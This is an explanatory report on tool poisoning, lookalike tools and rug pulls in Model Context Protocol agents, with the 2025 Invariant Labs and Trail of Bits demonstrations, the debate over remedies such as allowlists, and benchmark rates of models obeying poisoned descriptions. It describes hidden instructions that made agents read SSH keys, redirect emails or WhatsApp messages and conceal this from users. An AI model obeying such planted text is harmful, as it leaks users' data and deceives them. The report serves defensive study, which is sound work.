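# Fake and Poisoned Tools in AI Agent Systems, and Allowlists of Approved Tools as a Defence

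## How an agent finds, chooses and calls a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks. A language model on its own only produces text, so to act it must call tools, which are functions outside the model that do things such as send an email or read a file. Companies and individual developers publish tools for others to connect, and they also write the descriptions from which the model learns what each tool does. Attackers can publish tools too. An attacker's tool may imitate a trusted one, so that it receives requests and data meant for the real tool, or its description may contain a hidden instruction that leads the agent to hand over files or passwords. In either case, the user may see only a finished task. One defence is an allowlist, which is a list of approved tools. The agent's software blocks any tool that is not on it.

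Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

### Hosts, servers and registries

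The host is the application the user works with, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and connects to servers, the programs that offer tools. The architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026) uses "client" for the part of the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to three servers has three clients.

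A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on its publisher's computers and receives only what the host sends it over the web. A local server can access more data because it is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions unless somebody has confined it, so it can open files that the model never touched. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" for this reason.

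Users find servers in registries, which are public catalogues. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It stores no code, and each entry gives a server's name and points to a web address or to a package on a hosting site such as npm or PyPI. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, but the registry leaves code scanning to the hosting sites and to the marketplaces that use its data. An entry therefore shows who published a server but very little about what the server does. If an entry impersonates a legitimate service, users can flag it after publication and the maintainers can then remove it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) launch post. Users can also add servers without using a registry, for instance by copying a colleague's configuration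 file.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a host to two servers, one for files and one for mail, and types "email this invoice to the client".

By then, the host has already asked each server for its list of tools. The mail server has replied with an entry that contains a name (`send_email`), a description ("Send an email, with optional attachments") and an input format that lists and briefly describes the recipient, subject, body and attachment. The file server has replied with a similar entry for `read_file`. The weather lookup example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the same structure, including a note that the location should be a city name or zip code.

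The host then combines the lists from all its servers and places the result in the model's input. Anthropic's *Define tools*, for example, describes how the company's programming interface builds a system prompt (standing text that comes before the conversation) from the tool definitions. Some descriptions can be added later. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a search function that loads rarely used tools only when the model needs them.

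Tool names are unique only within one server, so a list combined from several servers may contain two tools named `send_email`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each name. It warns against using the server's stated name as the identifier, since two servers may have the same one.

The model now has the user's sentence and the list of tools. To find out what is in the invoice and who the client is, it writes a call to `read_file` with the document's location as the argument. The model only writes the call. The host intercepts it, passes it to the file server, and adds the returned text, which includes the client's email address, to the conversation. The model then writes a second call, to `send_email`, and fills in the recipient, the subject, a polite message and the invoice.

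The host may then pause and show the call to the user. The November 2025 specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, while the current tools page recommends human review and leaves interface design to developers. If nobody objects, the host sends the call to the mail server. The server runs its code and returns a short message, perhaps "Email sent", with a flag indicating that no error occurred. The host adds this to the conversation, and the model tells the user that the invoice has been sent.

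The protocol revision of 28 July 2026 changed parts of this exchange but not its order. Earlier versions opened with a handshake and continued in a session. The revision removed both, so every request now carries its own version number and details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host may still ask a server to describe itself first, but this step is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) cautions that the server reports its own name and that hosts should not rely on that name for security decisions. Servers now specify how long a host may reuse a tool list, with five minutes given in the official example. Calls over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between host and server can read it and decide whether to let the call through.

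A server's list of tools may still change at any time. A host that has subscribed to change notifications fetches the new list when it receives one and updates the model's tools during the conversation. The cycle described in the architecture guide has no step where the user approves the tools again.

### Where the publisher's text reaches the model

In the invoice example, the mail server's publisher wrote three pieces of text that ended up in the model's input: the description, the input format and the returned message. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, the model uses the description while it plans, the notes in the input format while it fills in arguments, and the result while it considers what to do next. A description is free text with no limit on length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli also read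 the code of eleven frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and found none that checked descriptions before passing them to the model.

Publishers can also influence models through a server's general instructions on how to use its tools, which some hosts put in the system prompt. These instructions are meant to change what models do, and they do. A developer writing on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog ran 40 code-review sessions with GitHub's server, half of them with instructions that gave a preferred order of calls. The models followed that order in 17 of 20 sessions with the instructions and in 12 of 20 without. The whole gain came from the smaller model, GPT-5-Mini, which went from 2 sessions in 10 to 8, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 10 to 9. As an example of useful guidance, the post gives a database server's note that its export tool requires a tool from a separate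 file server. An honest publisher may therefore have good reason to write about other publishers' tools, which makes it hard to ban the practice outright.

A model receives all of this as text, alongside the user's request. Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event, according to a post on tool annotations by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the attacker puts the instruction in a tool's description or other metadata, the attack is called tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025.

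The maintainers' post uses programmer Simon Willison's test for when injection can lead to theft. The agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Researchers have met all three conditions with a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The invoice request can also meet them if the invoice came from someone else, because the file server reads private documents, the invoice is outside text, and the mail server sends messages to anyone. Each tool is fairly harmless alone, and the maintainers conclude that the risk comes from the session as a whole rather than from any single server.

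### What the model cannot see

The model learns what a tool did only from the message it returns. If the code behind `send_email` delivers an invoice to the client and also sends a copy to an attacker, it can return the same "Email sent" as a legitimate tool. The error flag doesn't help, because the server sets it. The host's log shows a correct call followed by a normal reply. This is a silent leak, in which data reaches an attacker while the task appears to succeed and the user sees no error or warning.

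The Model Context Protocol is designed to limit what a server can learn. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to "see into" one another. An attacker who wants data from the agent must therefore get it through a call, and can do so in three ways.

An attacker can steal data through tool calls in three ways. The simplest is for the tool's own code to copy its input. The model does not have to be deceived during the call, since it sends an invoice to a mail tool exactly as the user asked. (A hostile local server can also read files on the machine without waiting for a call.) The second way is to get the model to put a secret in an argument. An injected instruction leads the model to fetch something the task does not need, such as a file of passwords, and include it in a call to the attacker's tool. The third is to get the model to misuse a trusted tool, for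 instance by adding a recipient to an email that an honest mail server then delivers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes how one compromised server can affect calls to uncompromised servers in this way.

Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment gives some idea of how the routes that depend on the model occur in practice. They connected agents to an honest server and a hostile one, planted a secret file in the workspace, and ran a web server that stood in for the attacker. They counted 2,113 test cases as successful attacks. In 742 of these, a request reached the attacker's address, which only the honest server's web tools could contact, and 255 of those requests carried the secret. In another 1,067, the model put the attacker's address in a call to a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call and sent nothing on. The split between these two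 figures depends on how the researchers wrote their scenarios, so it doesn't predict the split in real attacks. However, a defence that watched only the hostile server's tools, or only the trusted ones, would have missed a large share of the successful attacks.

### The five leak cases

The attacks differ in where the hostile element enters and how the data leaves. Five cases cover most of them, and a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

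1. Lookalike installed by the user. The user means to install a well-known mail server and installs an imitation. It may send mail perfectly well, and its own code copies whatever passes through it.

2. Lookalike chosen by the agent beside the real tool. The host has connected both the real mail server and an imitation, and the model picks the imitation on the strength of its name or description. The data leaves as in the previous case, through the tool's own code, although the user did install the right server.

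3. Hidden instruction in a description. The model obeys an instruction in a tool's metadata and either puts a secret in an argument of the attacker's tool or misdirects a trusted one. If a description on one server changes how the model uses a tool from another, the attack is shadowing, and the model need never call the poisoned tool at all.

4. Approved tool changed later. The tool was harmless when the user approved it, and its publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, then alters it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. New code can copy the tool's input, and a new description can open either of the other routes. With a remote server the publisher can replace the code and leave the description as it was, so that the host receives the same tool list as before.

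5. Hostile text in an approved tool's result. Every server is honest, but one of them fetches text that an outsider wrote, such as an invoice with an instruction hidden in it. The model obeys, and the data leaves in an argument or through a misdirected tool: the mail server, working as its publisher intended, delivers the user's documents to the address the model gave it.

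## The April 2025 disclosures and the debate over them

Between 1 and 9 April 2025, Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, published working demonstrations of three of the five leak cases: a hidden instruction in a tool's description, a tool that changes after it is approved, and hostile text in a legitimate tool's result. Its researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer wrote the posts. Critics did not dispute that the attacks worked, but they disagreed about who was responsible for the problem and so who should fix it.

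### Two attacks on Cursor

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a coding assistant that acts as an MCP host. In the first, a hostile server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool also accepted a free-text note, which addition doesn't need. Its description began with a plain sentence about adding, then instructed the model to read two files on the user's machine, copy their contents into the note and not mention this to the user. One file was Cursor's own configuration, which typically holds credentials for the user's other servers. The other was a private SSH key, which lets anyone who has it log in to other computers.

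When the user asked for a sum, the model read both files and put their contents in the call. Cursor asked for permission before it ran the tool, but the window showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the entire key. According to Beurer-Kellner's personal blog, Cursor did not display tool descriptions either, so the user could not have read the instruction beforehand. The user approved an addition, and the tool did add the numbers. The attack worked because the model had the full description and access to the files, while the user saw little more than a name.

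For the email experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent mail and a hostile one that again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained instructions for using the mail tool. The model was to send every email to the attacker's address, for an invented technical reason, and hide this from the user. When the user asked Cursor to email somebody else, the model called the trusted mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.

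The attack worked without the model calling the addition tool, so a list of the tools it used would have looked normal. In the log, the wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the mail call. The attack succeeded because Cursor, like most hosts, combined the tool descriptions from all its servers into one text, where one publisher's description could change how the model used another publisher's tools.

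Invariant reported no success rate for either experiment and did not say which model Cursor was running. The experiments show that the attacks were possible against a popular host, but not how often they would succeed.

### The WhatsApp demonstrations

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a rug pull. The host was connected to a trusted server that read and sent the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a hostile server whose tool returned a fact of the day. When the user approved the hostile tool, its description was a single harmless sentence. The second time the hostile server started, it supplied a different description. The host accepted it without asking the user again, because hosts at that time did not notify users of such changes.

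The new description led the model to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's when it sent a WhatsApp message, and to add the user's recent chats to the message. The model could send only what was already in the conversation, so if the user had not asked the agent to look at any chats, the attacker would have received only the new message.

Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop both asked users to confirm each call. In this case the confirmation window showed a call to a trusted tool, a phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The same message also contained the stolen chats, but a long run of spaces pushed them past the right edge of the window, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A careful user could have noticed the unfamiliar number, but people who rely on their contact list seldom know numbers by heart.

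Invariant pointed out that sandboxing the hostile server (isolating it from the rest of the machine) would not have helped. The trivia server only supplied a paragraph of text, which the model acted on. It never communicated with the WhatsApp server or touched its data.

On 9 April Invariant added an experiment with no hostile server. The attacker needed only the user's phone number, and sent a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the result included the message. The model followed the instructions and sent the attacker the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

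The researchers found this attack somewhat harder. The wording that had worked in the trivia tool's description failed in a message until they made it appear to come after the end of the chat data. They hypothesized that models may give less weight to tool results than to descriptions, partly because developers train them to rank sources of instructions and partly because results are less prominent in the model's input. If that is right, attackers who publish a tool have an advantage over those who can only send a message.

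### Two meanings of "shadowing"

Within days of the first disclosure, Elena Cross repeated Invariant's findings for a general audience of programmers in a post titled *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*. It listed four risks: unsafe system commands, tool poisoning, rug pulls and "cross-server tool shadowing". Unsafe commands are an ordinary programming mistake, in which a server passes unchecked text to the operating system. An honest publisher can make this mistake and can fix it without changing the model. Cross reported that the security company Equixly had found unsafe commands in over 43% of the servers it tested.

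The post stated that MCP had no authentication standard, although the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of 26 March included an optional one. It also promoted a planned scanning product, ScanMCP.com. Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News noticed that the author's account was new that day, found no other trace of an Elena Cross, and suspected that the post was an AI-written advertisement. Nobody there established who had written it.

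Cross also used "shadowing" differently from Invariant. Cross wrote that a hostile server "can override or intercept calls made to a trusted one", which would send the call to the wrong server. In Invariant's sense, a hostile tool description changes how the model uses a trusted tool, so the call goes to the right server with the wrong contents. Cross's first example, in which emails go to an attacker while appearing to go to someone else, comes from Invariant's experiment and involves no interception.

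Interception and Invariant's attack need different defences. If a hostile server intercepts calls, the host's log will show that server's name, and a host that labels each tool with its server can distinguish the hostile tool from the trusted one. Neither measure detects Invariant's attack, because the call goes to the trusted tool. Interception is closer to the lookalike cases, in which the agent or the user picks an imitation. Invariant's April demonstrations included no imitations, since the addition and trivia tools did not resemble anything the user already had. Academic papers from the same month did address imitation.

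### The supply-chain view

In the Hacker News thread on Cross's post, *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, the commenter anaisbetts argued that none of the attacks crossed a security boundary, because a local server can read an SSH key itself without tricking a model into doing it. On this view, installing a hostile server is the same mistake as installing a hostile code package or editor extension, and the remedy is to be careful about what one installs.

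Engineers at the payments company Block had taken a similar position the day before Invariant's first post. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, Rosenzweig, Virulkar and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most users installed servers with commands that let the server run any code on their machine. They called this a "well documented and understood supply chain problem", meaning the risk of depending on other people's code.

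The argument fits the addition experiment well. Beurer-Kellner's blog describes a small local server, although one commenter replied to anaisbetts that Invariant's hostile server was remote and so could not have reached the files by itself. The local server's own code could have directly taken everything the attacker gained. It could also have searched Cursor's configuration file for credentials to the user's other services.

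The argument fails if the same tool runs on a remote server, because that server needs the model's help to get the key. Another commenter, jstanley, gave the example of a user who lets an agent read a key and also connects a weather tool from some unknown company. The user may not realise that the weather company can now get the key too. Others in the thread called this a "confused deputy" attack, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse powers that the outsider lacks. In its *Research Briefing* (2025), the cloud security company Wiz likewise compared installing a local server to installing any unknown program, but warned that a remote server could still reach local files through the host's other tools.

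The supply-chain view also does not account for the hostile WhatsApp message. None of the programs in that experiment was malicious, so vetting each of them would not have protected the user's contacts.

Beurer-Kellner answered people who said they would never install a hostile tool by pointing to the rug pull, in which a tool changes after it is installed. One check at installation is therefore not enough, but this does not rule out the supply-chain approach, because software teams have long dealt with changing packages by fixing the version they use. Wiz noted, however, that the MCP specification at the time had no pinning, signing or package locking.

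Remote servers are harder to handle this way, because the user has no copy of the code. Beurer-Kellner added in the thread that a server can change its tools at any time, and can do so for a single user. A reviewer might therefore inspect a harmless description while a victim's agent receives a hostile one.

### The prompt-injection view

On 9 April, Willison (2025) argued in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that the vulnerabilities are "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself" but arise whenever a developer gives tools to a model that may read untrusted text. Willison asked what would happen if someone sent the user a WhatsApp message with instructions in it. In an addition to its own post, dated the same day, Invariant described running such an attack.

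Beurer-Kellner's position was closer to this than Invariant's headlines suggest. On Hacker News, he described the problem as a special form of prompt injection and said that isolating servers from each other's code was not the issue. Later that month, Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) also classed tool poisoning as a type of prompt injection.

The obvious fix would be a model that separates its user's instructions from everything else it reads. The commenter wat10000 called for such an "ironclad distinction" before anyone gives models control over privileged systems. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had already trained models to rank messages from the company, the developer and the user, but thought the result too unreliable for serious security. A third argued that training can make an unwanted output less likely but cannot rule it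 out.

Beurer-Kellner objected that a strict separation would make agents much less useful, because an agent asked to install a library has to open the library's instructions and follow them. wat10000 saw those instructions as information about how to reach the user's goal, so the agent should follow a step that unpacks a file but refuse one that uploads the user's Bitcoin wallets. This is a good account of what a sensible agent would do, but the model still has to judge which steps serve the goal, and the attacker writes text to mislead that judgement. The addition tool's description, for example, presented the file reading as necessary for the tool to work.

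Prompt injection played a part in all four demonstrations, since the model obeyed a stranger's text each time, but the attacks also relied on other weaknesses. The trivia server needed a host that accepted a new description without asking, and the addition attack needed a window that left out the input. The same wording worked in a description but failed in a message, which suggests that where a host puts outside text affects how readily a model obeys it. Host developers can change all of these without waiting for better models. Willison was pessimistic about the models themselves, writing that there was still no convincing way to handle prompt injection more than two and a half years after people had identified it.

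### The view that MCP is at fault

Invariant called its finding a critical vulnerability in MCP. It argued that the protocol as implemented placed too much trust in tool descriptions and gave users too little visibility into them, and that the protocol, servers and hosts would all have to change. The security firm Trail of Bits developed this argument on 21 April in *Jumping the line*, which gave the name "line jumping" to a server's ability to influence a model through its tool descriptions before anyone calls one of its tools.

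In Trail of Bits' example, a hostile tool's description claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was really a command that opened the user's home folder to everyone with access to the machine. Claude Desktop and the other hosts and models the firm tested followed the instruction when they used other tools.

Trail of Bits argued that this undermines two of MCP's safeguards. Hosts are supposed to get the user's consent before they call a tool, so a tool that nobody has called should be harmless. MCP also keeps servers apart, so one compromised server should not affect the others. A hostile description gets around both safeguards because the model carries the attacker's instructions from one server to another.

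The point about separation is strong, and the email experiment supports it. The point about consent needs a qualification. The description affects the model before any call, but the harm in the example comes later, when the model runs an altered command, so a host that asks for approval then still gives the user a chance to refuse. Trail of Bits answered that this chance often gives little protection. Many coding assistants let users turn on automatic execution. People also tend to ask an assistant for help at the edge of their own knowledge, where they are least able to spot a harmful addition to a command, so they can end up approving commands without really checking them.

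Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) showed a quieter attack. The hostile tool description had no effect until an ordinary phrase came up in the conversation, and then it made the model send the whole conversation to the hostile tool. An attacker could choose a more selective trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account. Unlike the email attack, this one requires a call to the attacker's tool, so a window that showed the full input would expose it. The firm thought the attack would most likely come through the supply chain, for instance through a hostile server in a registry or a back door in an existing project. Because such an operation takes considerable resources and one alert researcher can end it, an attacker would have good reason to keep it inactive most of the time.

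Invariant wrote that MCP's security model assumes descriptions to be trustworthy. However, the protocol's designers told developers in the specification to consider "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, according to a copy hosted by the server registry Glama (2025). They also made the host responsible for enforcing the boundaries between servers. The designers had therefore seen at least part of the danger, but they gave host developers no practical way to act on the warning, since a model has to read a tool's description to use the tool.

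MCP contributed most clearly to the rug pull, because it let servers change their tool descriptions without any way to check the new version against the approved one. The hostile message had the least to do with MCP, since it would threaten any agent that could read and send messages, whatever standard connected its tools.

### Remedies proposed that month, and the place of allowlists

By the end of April, participants in the debate had proposed most of the defences that developers still discuss. The demonstrations give a rough test of each.

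| Remedy | Who proposed it in spring 2025 | Effect on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Show users the full description | Invariant Labs, Cross, Willison | Exposes the addition and email attacks to a user who reads closely; does nothing about the hostile message |
| Pin tools, or warn when a description changes | Invariant Labs, Cross, Willison, Trail of Bits | Catches the trivia tool's switch; misses a description that was hostile from the start |
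| Enforce boundaries between servers | Invariant Labs, Beurer-Kellner | Could stop the email and trivia attacks; does not stop the hostile message, which needs only the WhatsApp server |
| Keep a human who can refuse each call | Willison, Trail of Bits | Cursor already asked for confirmation, but its windows hid the stolen data |
| Filter suspicious text | Trail of Bits, Microsoft | Could stop any of the four if the filter recognises the text |
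| Allow only approved servers or packages | Rosenzweig and colleagues, Wiz, Microsoft, Beurer-Kellner | Keeps out an unapproved hostile server; does not stop the hostile message |

Several of these proposals came from companies with a commercial interest in them. Invariant's recommendation on boundaries named its own software, and Microsoft's on filtering named its own product, Prompt Shields. The advice may still be right, but neither company published test results with it. Trail of Bits built its recommendations into a program the following July. Its *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced the program, a wrapper that pins descriptions and a server's general instructions and can pass them to a scanner.

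Beurer-Kellner wondered whether MCP needed cross-origin policies, the rules by which web browsers limit what one site can do with another's data. On Hacker News, the commenter lsaferite proposed a simpler version. Once private data enters a session, the host would mark the session as tainted and block all calls to untrusted servers. The marking would have to happen outside the model, because an attacker could have misled the model before the data arrived. This block would have stopped the addition attack but not the email attack, where the data left through a trusted server. Strict boundaries also cause problems for honest publishers, who sometimes need to mention one another's tools.

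Willison advised treating the Model Context Protocol's recommendations on human control as requirements. Under the November 2024 specification, there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. The July 2026 revision of the tools page still uses "SHOULD". A requirement to ask the user would have made no difference in the WhatsApp attack, since Cursor did ask. Willison therefore also wanted hosts to show the complete call, without hidden scrollbars. Even then, an attacker can have the model encode the stolen data so that the user sees only meaningless characters.

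Allowlists came up mostly outside the main argument. Invariant's posts did not propose them, and neither did Cross or Willison. Trail of Bits told users to connect only to trusted sources, which is similar advice but leaves each user to follow it. Rosenzweig and colleagues had gone further on 31 March and recommended allow lists on company agents, so that employees could use only servers checked in advance. Wiz suggested that companies which already restrict the programs on their machines do the same for MCP servers and keep an internal registry of trusted ones. Microsoft recommended that organisations ensure only approved packages and applications are in use. The mitigations Beurer-Kellner listed on his own blog included a rule that hosts accept tools only from verified or signed sources.

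All four presented approval mainly as a control on where software comes from. None of them explained what an agent should do after a refusal, or whether the user should see an error. Block's *Agent Guardrails and Controls* (2026) later acknowledged that the March 2025 post had not covered injection attacks by MCP servers themselves, because the company then had no advice on them that it believed would help. An allowlist does give some protection against such attacks, because the descriptions of a server that the host never connects to cannot reach the model. It would have kept out Invariant's addition server if nobody had approved that server. The trivia server is a harder case, because a reviewer could reasonably have approved it when it offered only a harmless fact.

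In the same thread, the commenter TeMPOraL raised an early objection to approved lists in general, arguing that MCP was attractive because users could combine any tools they liked, and that most of the reported vulnerabilities were also its main features. In TeMPOraL's view, locking MCP down would either make it nearly useless or lead to something like the mobile app stores, where a few large companies decide what everyone else may install. The objection applies most strongly to a single list for everyone. Rosenzweig and colleagues had in mind lists that each company would keep for its own agents, and the documentation of goose, Block's open-source agent, now describes such a list. By default, goose lets users install any server, but an administrator who wants stricter control can supply a list.

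## How often models obey poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a hidden instruction in a tool's description could make an agent leak data, but it published no success rates. Several research teams have since measured average success rates for this attack from about 20% to just over 50%. Rates for individual models range from zero to above 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each team tested and what it counted as a success.

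### Counting the calls a model writes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large test of tool poisoning. They wrote poisoned tools for each of 45 working MCP servers, which had 353 real tools in total. Language models drafted the text and people checked it. Their paper reports 1,348 test cases, though other papers cite 1,312 or 1,497. In each case the researchers put the poisoned description in the model's input beside the server's real tools, entered an ordinary request, and recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments.

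A case counted as a success only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The cases followed three templates. In one, the poisoned tool offered something useful, such as telling the time, and a request for the time triggered the instruction. In another, it appeared to be a background process and took effect when the user asked for something related, such as creating a file. In the third, the instruction changed an argument but not the model's choice of tool, as when Invariant redirected emails. This worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, against 36.7% for the useful tool and 26.7% for the background process. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to catch because the call itself is the one the user wanted.

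Models obeyed poisoned descriptions 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. The open model Qwen3-14B had the lowest, 5.1%, with its reasoning mode (working through a problem in writing before answering) switched off. Models hardly ever refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction.

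In 18.9% of the failed attacks, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these as failures because such a call is easier to notice, but a real attacker might be content with it, since the tool's own code would then run. In another respect, the scoring was generous to the attacker. In the paper's examples for two of the templates, the malicious action is to read a private key, which brings the key into the conversation but doesn't send it anywhere.

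The wording of the attack made a large difference. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, hides hostile instructions in tool results. When the team moved those instructions into tool descriptions, they succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B with reasoning, while attacks written specifically for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time on the same model. Invariant had found the reverse with WhatsApp, where wording that worked in a description failed in a message. A low success rate for borrowed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle attacks written for the place where they appear.

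### Descriptions tuned by software

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned descriptions that software had refined automatically. They used the 548 MCPTox cases with the background-process template, in which the model never has to call the poisoned tool. An attack succeeded if the model called the legitimate tool the attacker had chosen.

Averaged over 12 model settings, the rate rose from 37% with the hand-written descriptions to 53% with the tuned ones. It rose by more than 10 percentage points in eight settings but barely changed for DeepSeek-R1, where it was already 66%. The tuned descriptions were also harder to detect.

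The highest rate, 84.2%, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues report that the hand-written cases succeeded 48.2% of the time against that model. Wang and colleagues had measured 1.2% for the same model and template, and at most 6.8% when they added emphatic wording. The two teams' baselines agree to within 11 points for the other eleven settings, so they must have run GPT-3.5 Turbo differently. The 82.9% for o1-mini is the safer figure to quote, because the baselines for that model are within three points of each other.

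### Running the calls and logging what arrived

Unlike those two teams, Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that stolen data reached a recipient, using the planted secret and the decoy web server described earlier. They tested every combination of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent, for a total of 9,720 test cases. Eleven of the twelve were frameworks, and the other was a baseline that called the model directly. In every case, the agent received a harmless request while connected to both the hostile server and the honest one, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests.

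A case counted as a success if a request reached the decoy server, or if the agent issued a call aimed at the decoy or the planted file. A call that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count. The researchers excluded 505 cases with errors or unsupported combinations and counted 2,113 successes in the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%.

Verified theft of the secret was much rarer. The 255 cases mentioned earlier made up 12.1% of the successes and about 2.8% of everything scored. The 1,067 calls to the hostile server's own tools could well have been thefts in a real attack, but the experiment cannot show how many would have carried the secret. In another 290 successes, the model read the planted file but there was no network traffic.

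The overall rate differed by only 0.1 points in a second full run, and 93.5% of cases received the same verdict. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

#### Frameworks

Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the baseline with no framework (25.3%), fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, so adding a typical framework gave no overall protection. This agrees with the researchers' finding that no framework's code inspected descriptions.

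The three exceptions had mechanical causes. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its call executor rarely completed the outgoing request, and the researchers warn against treating this as a security feature. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which shows tools to the model as Python code. Shaikh and Montaruli think this sidesteps safety training that used the standard tool format.

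The nine frameworks have similar average rates, but they can differ more on a single model. The gap between the best and worst framework for a given model had a median of 10 points and reached 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The framework may therefore still matter to somebody who has already chosen a model, although the average rates don't show which one to prefer.

Finished applications differ more visibly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four poisoned tools on seven host applications, run in November 2025. All four attacks worked in Cursor. Claude Desktop blocked three and partly blocked the other, and Cline, a coding extension, blocked three and failed to stop the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence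 for this is thin, because Cursor ran on its default mix of models while most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and because they credit several of the blocks to refusals by the model. Still, Claude Code and Claude Desktop ran the same model and got different results on the file-reading attack, so permissions and interface do have some effect.

#### Models

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Claude Fable 5 obeyed poisoned descriptions in 2 of 465 scored cases (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9% and GPT-5.5 in 12.4%. The highest rates were 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

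The figure for Fable 5 leaves out about 70 cases in which the provider's content filter stopped the exchange before the model produced anything. Leaving them out is reasonable because nothing leaked, but some of the protection Fable 5 users receive comes from this filter rather than from the model.

Results also varied by type of attack. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 cases. Instructions written in a language other than English and presented as a compliance rule worked in 66% of cases, which suggests that safety training carries over poorly between languages.

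### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The 72.8% figure is the worst model's rate and the 22.9% figure is an average, so the gap between them does not show that the problem has shrunk or that earlier tests exaggerated it. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest comparing their own worst model, at 49.7%, with MCPTox's 72.8%. That comparison is better, but the models, attacks and scoring rules still differ.

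MCPTox's scoring rule was looser than Shaikh and Montaruli's in one way and stricter in another. It counted calls that the model wrote even if the agent never sent them, which Shaikh and Montaruli would have rejected. But it required the model to misuse a legitimate tool, so it would not have counted the 1,067 calls to the hostile server's own tools that make up half of the later study's successes. MCPTox also used three attack templates, each fitted to the tools of a particular server, while the later study's 45 scenarios include several exotic methods that almost never worked and lower the average.

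DeepSeek-R1 obeyed poisoned descriptions in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's later study. R1 may have resisted the second set of attacks, or it may have used tools so poorly in that set-up that it failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the agents completed their tasks without poisoning, so it is impossible to tell from their data which explanation is right.

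*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured success differently, by checking the workspace after each attack to see whether the attacker's goal had been met. Its 2,000 attacks used real tools and covered 12 types, only one of which consisted simply of a hidden instruction in a description.

| Study | What was tested | What counted as success | Average | Lowest and highest model |
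|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings, 1,348 cases | Model writes a call to a legitimate tool that carries out the hidden instruction | 36.5% | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 12 model settings, 548 cases with tuned descriptions | Model calls the legitimate tool the attacker chose | 53% | 7.4% to 84.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (hidden instructions in descriptions only) | 10 models, real tools | Workspace shows the attacker's goal met | 20.2% | 0% to 66.9% |
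| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models in 12 set-ups, 45 scenarios | Request reaches the decoy, or agent issues a call aimed at it or at the planted file | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

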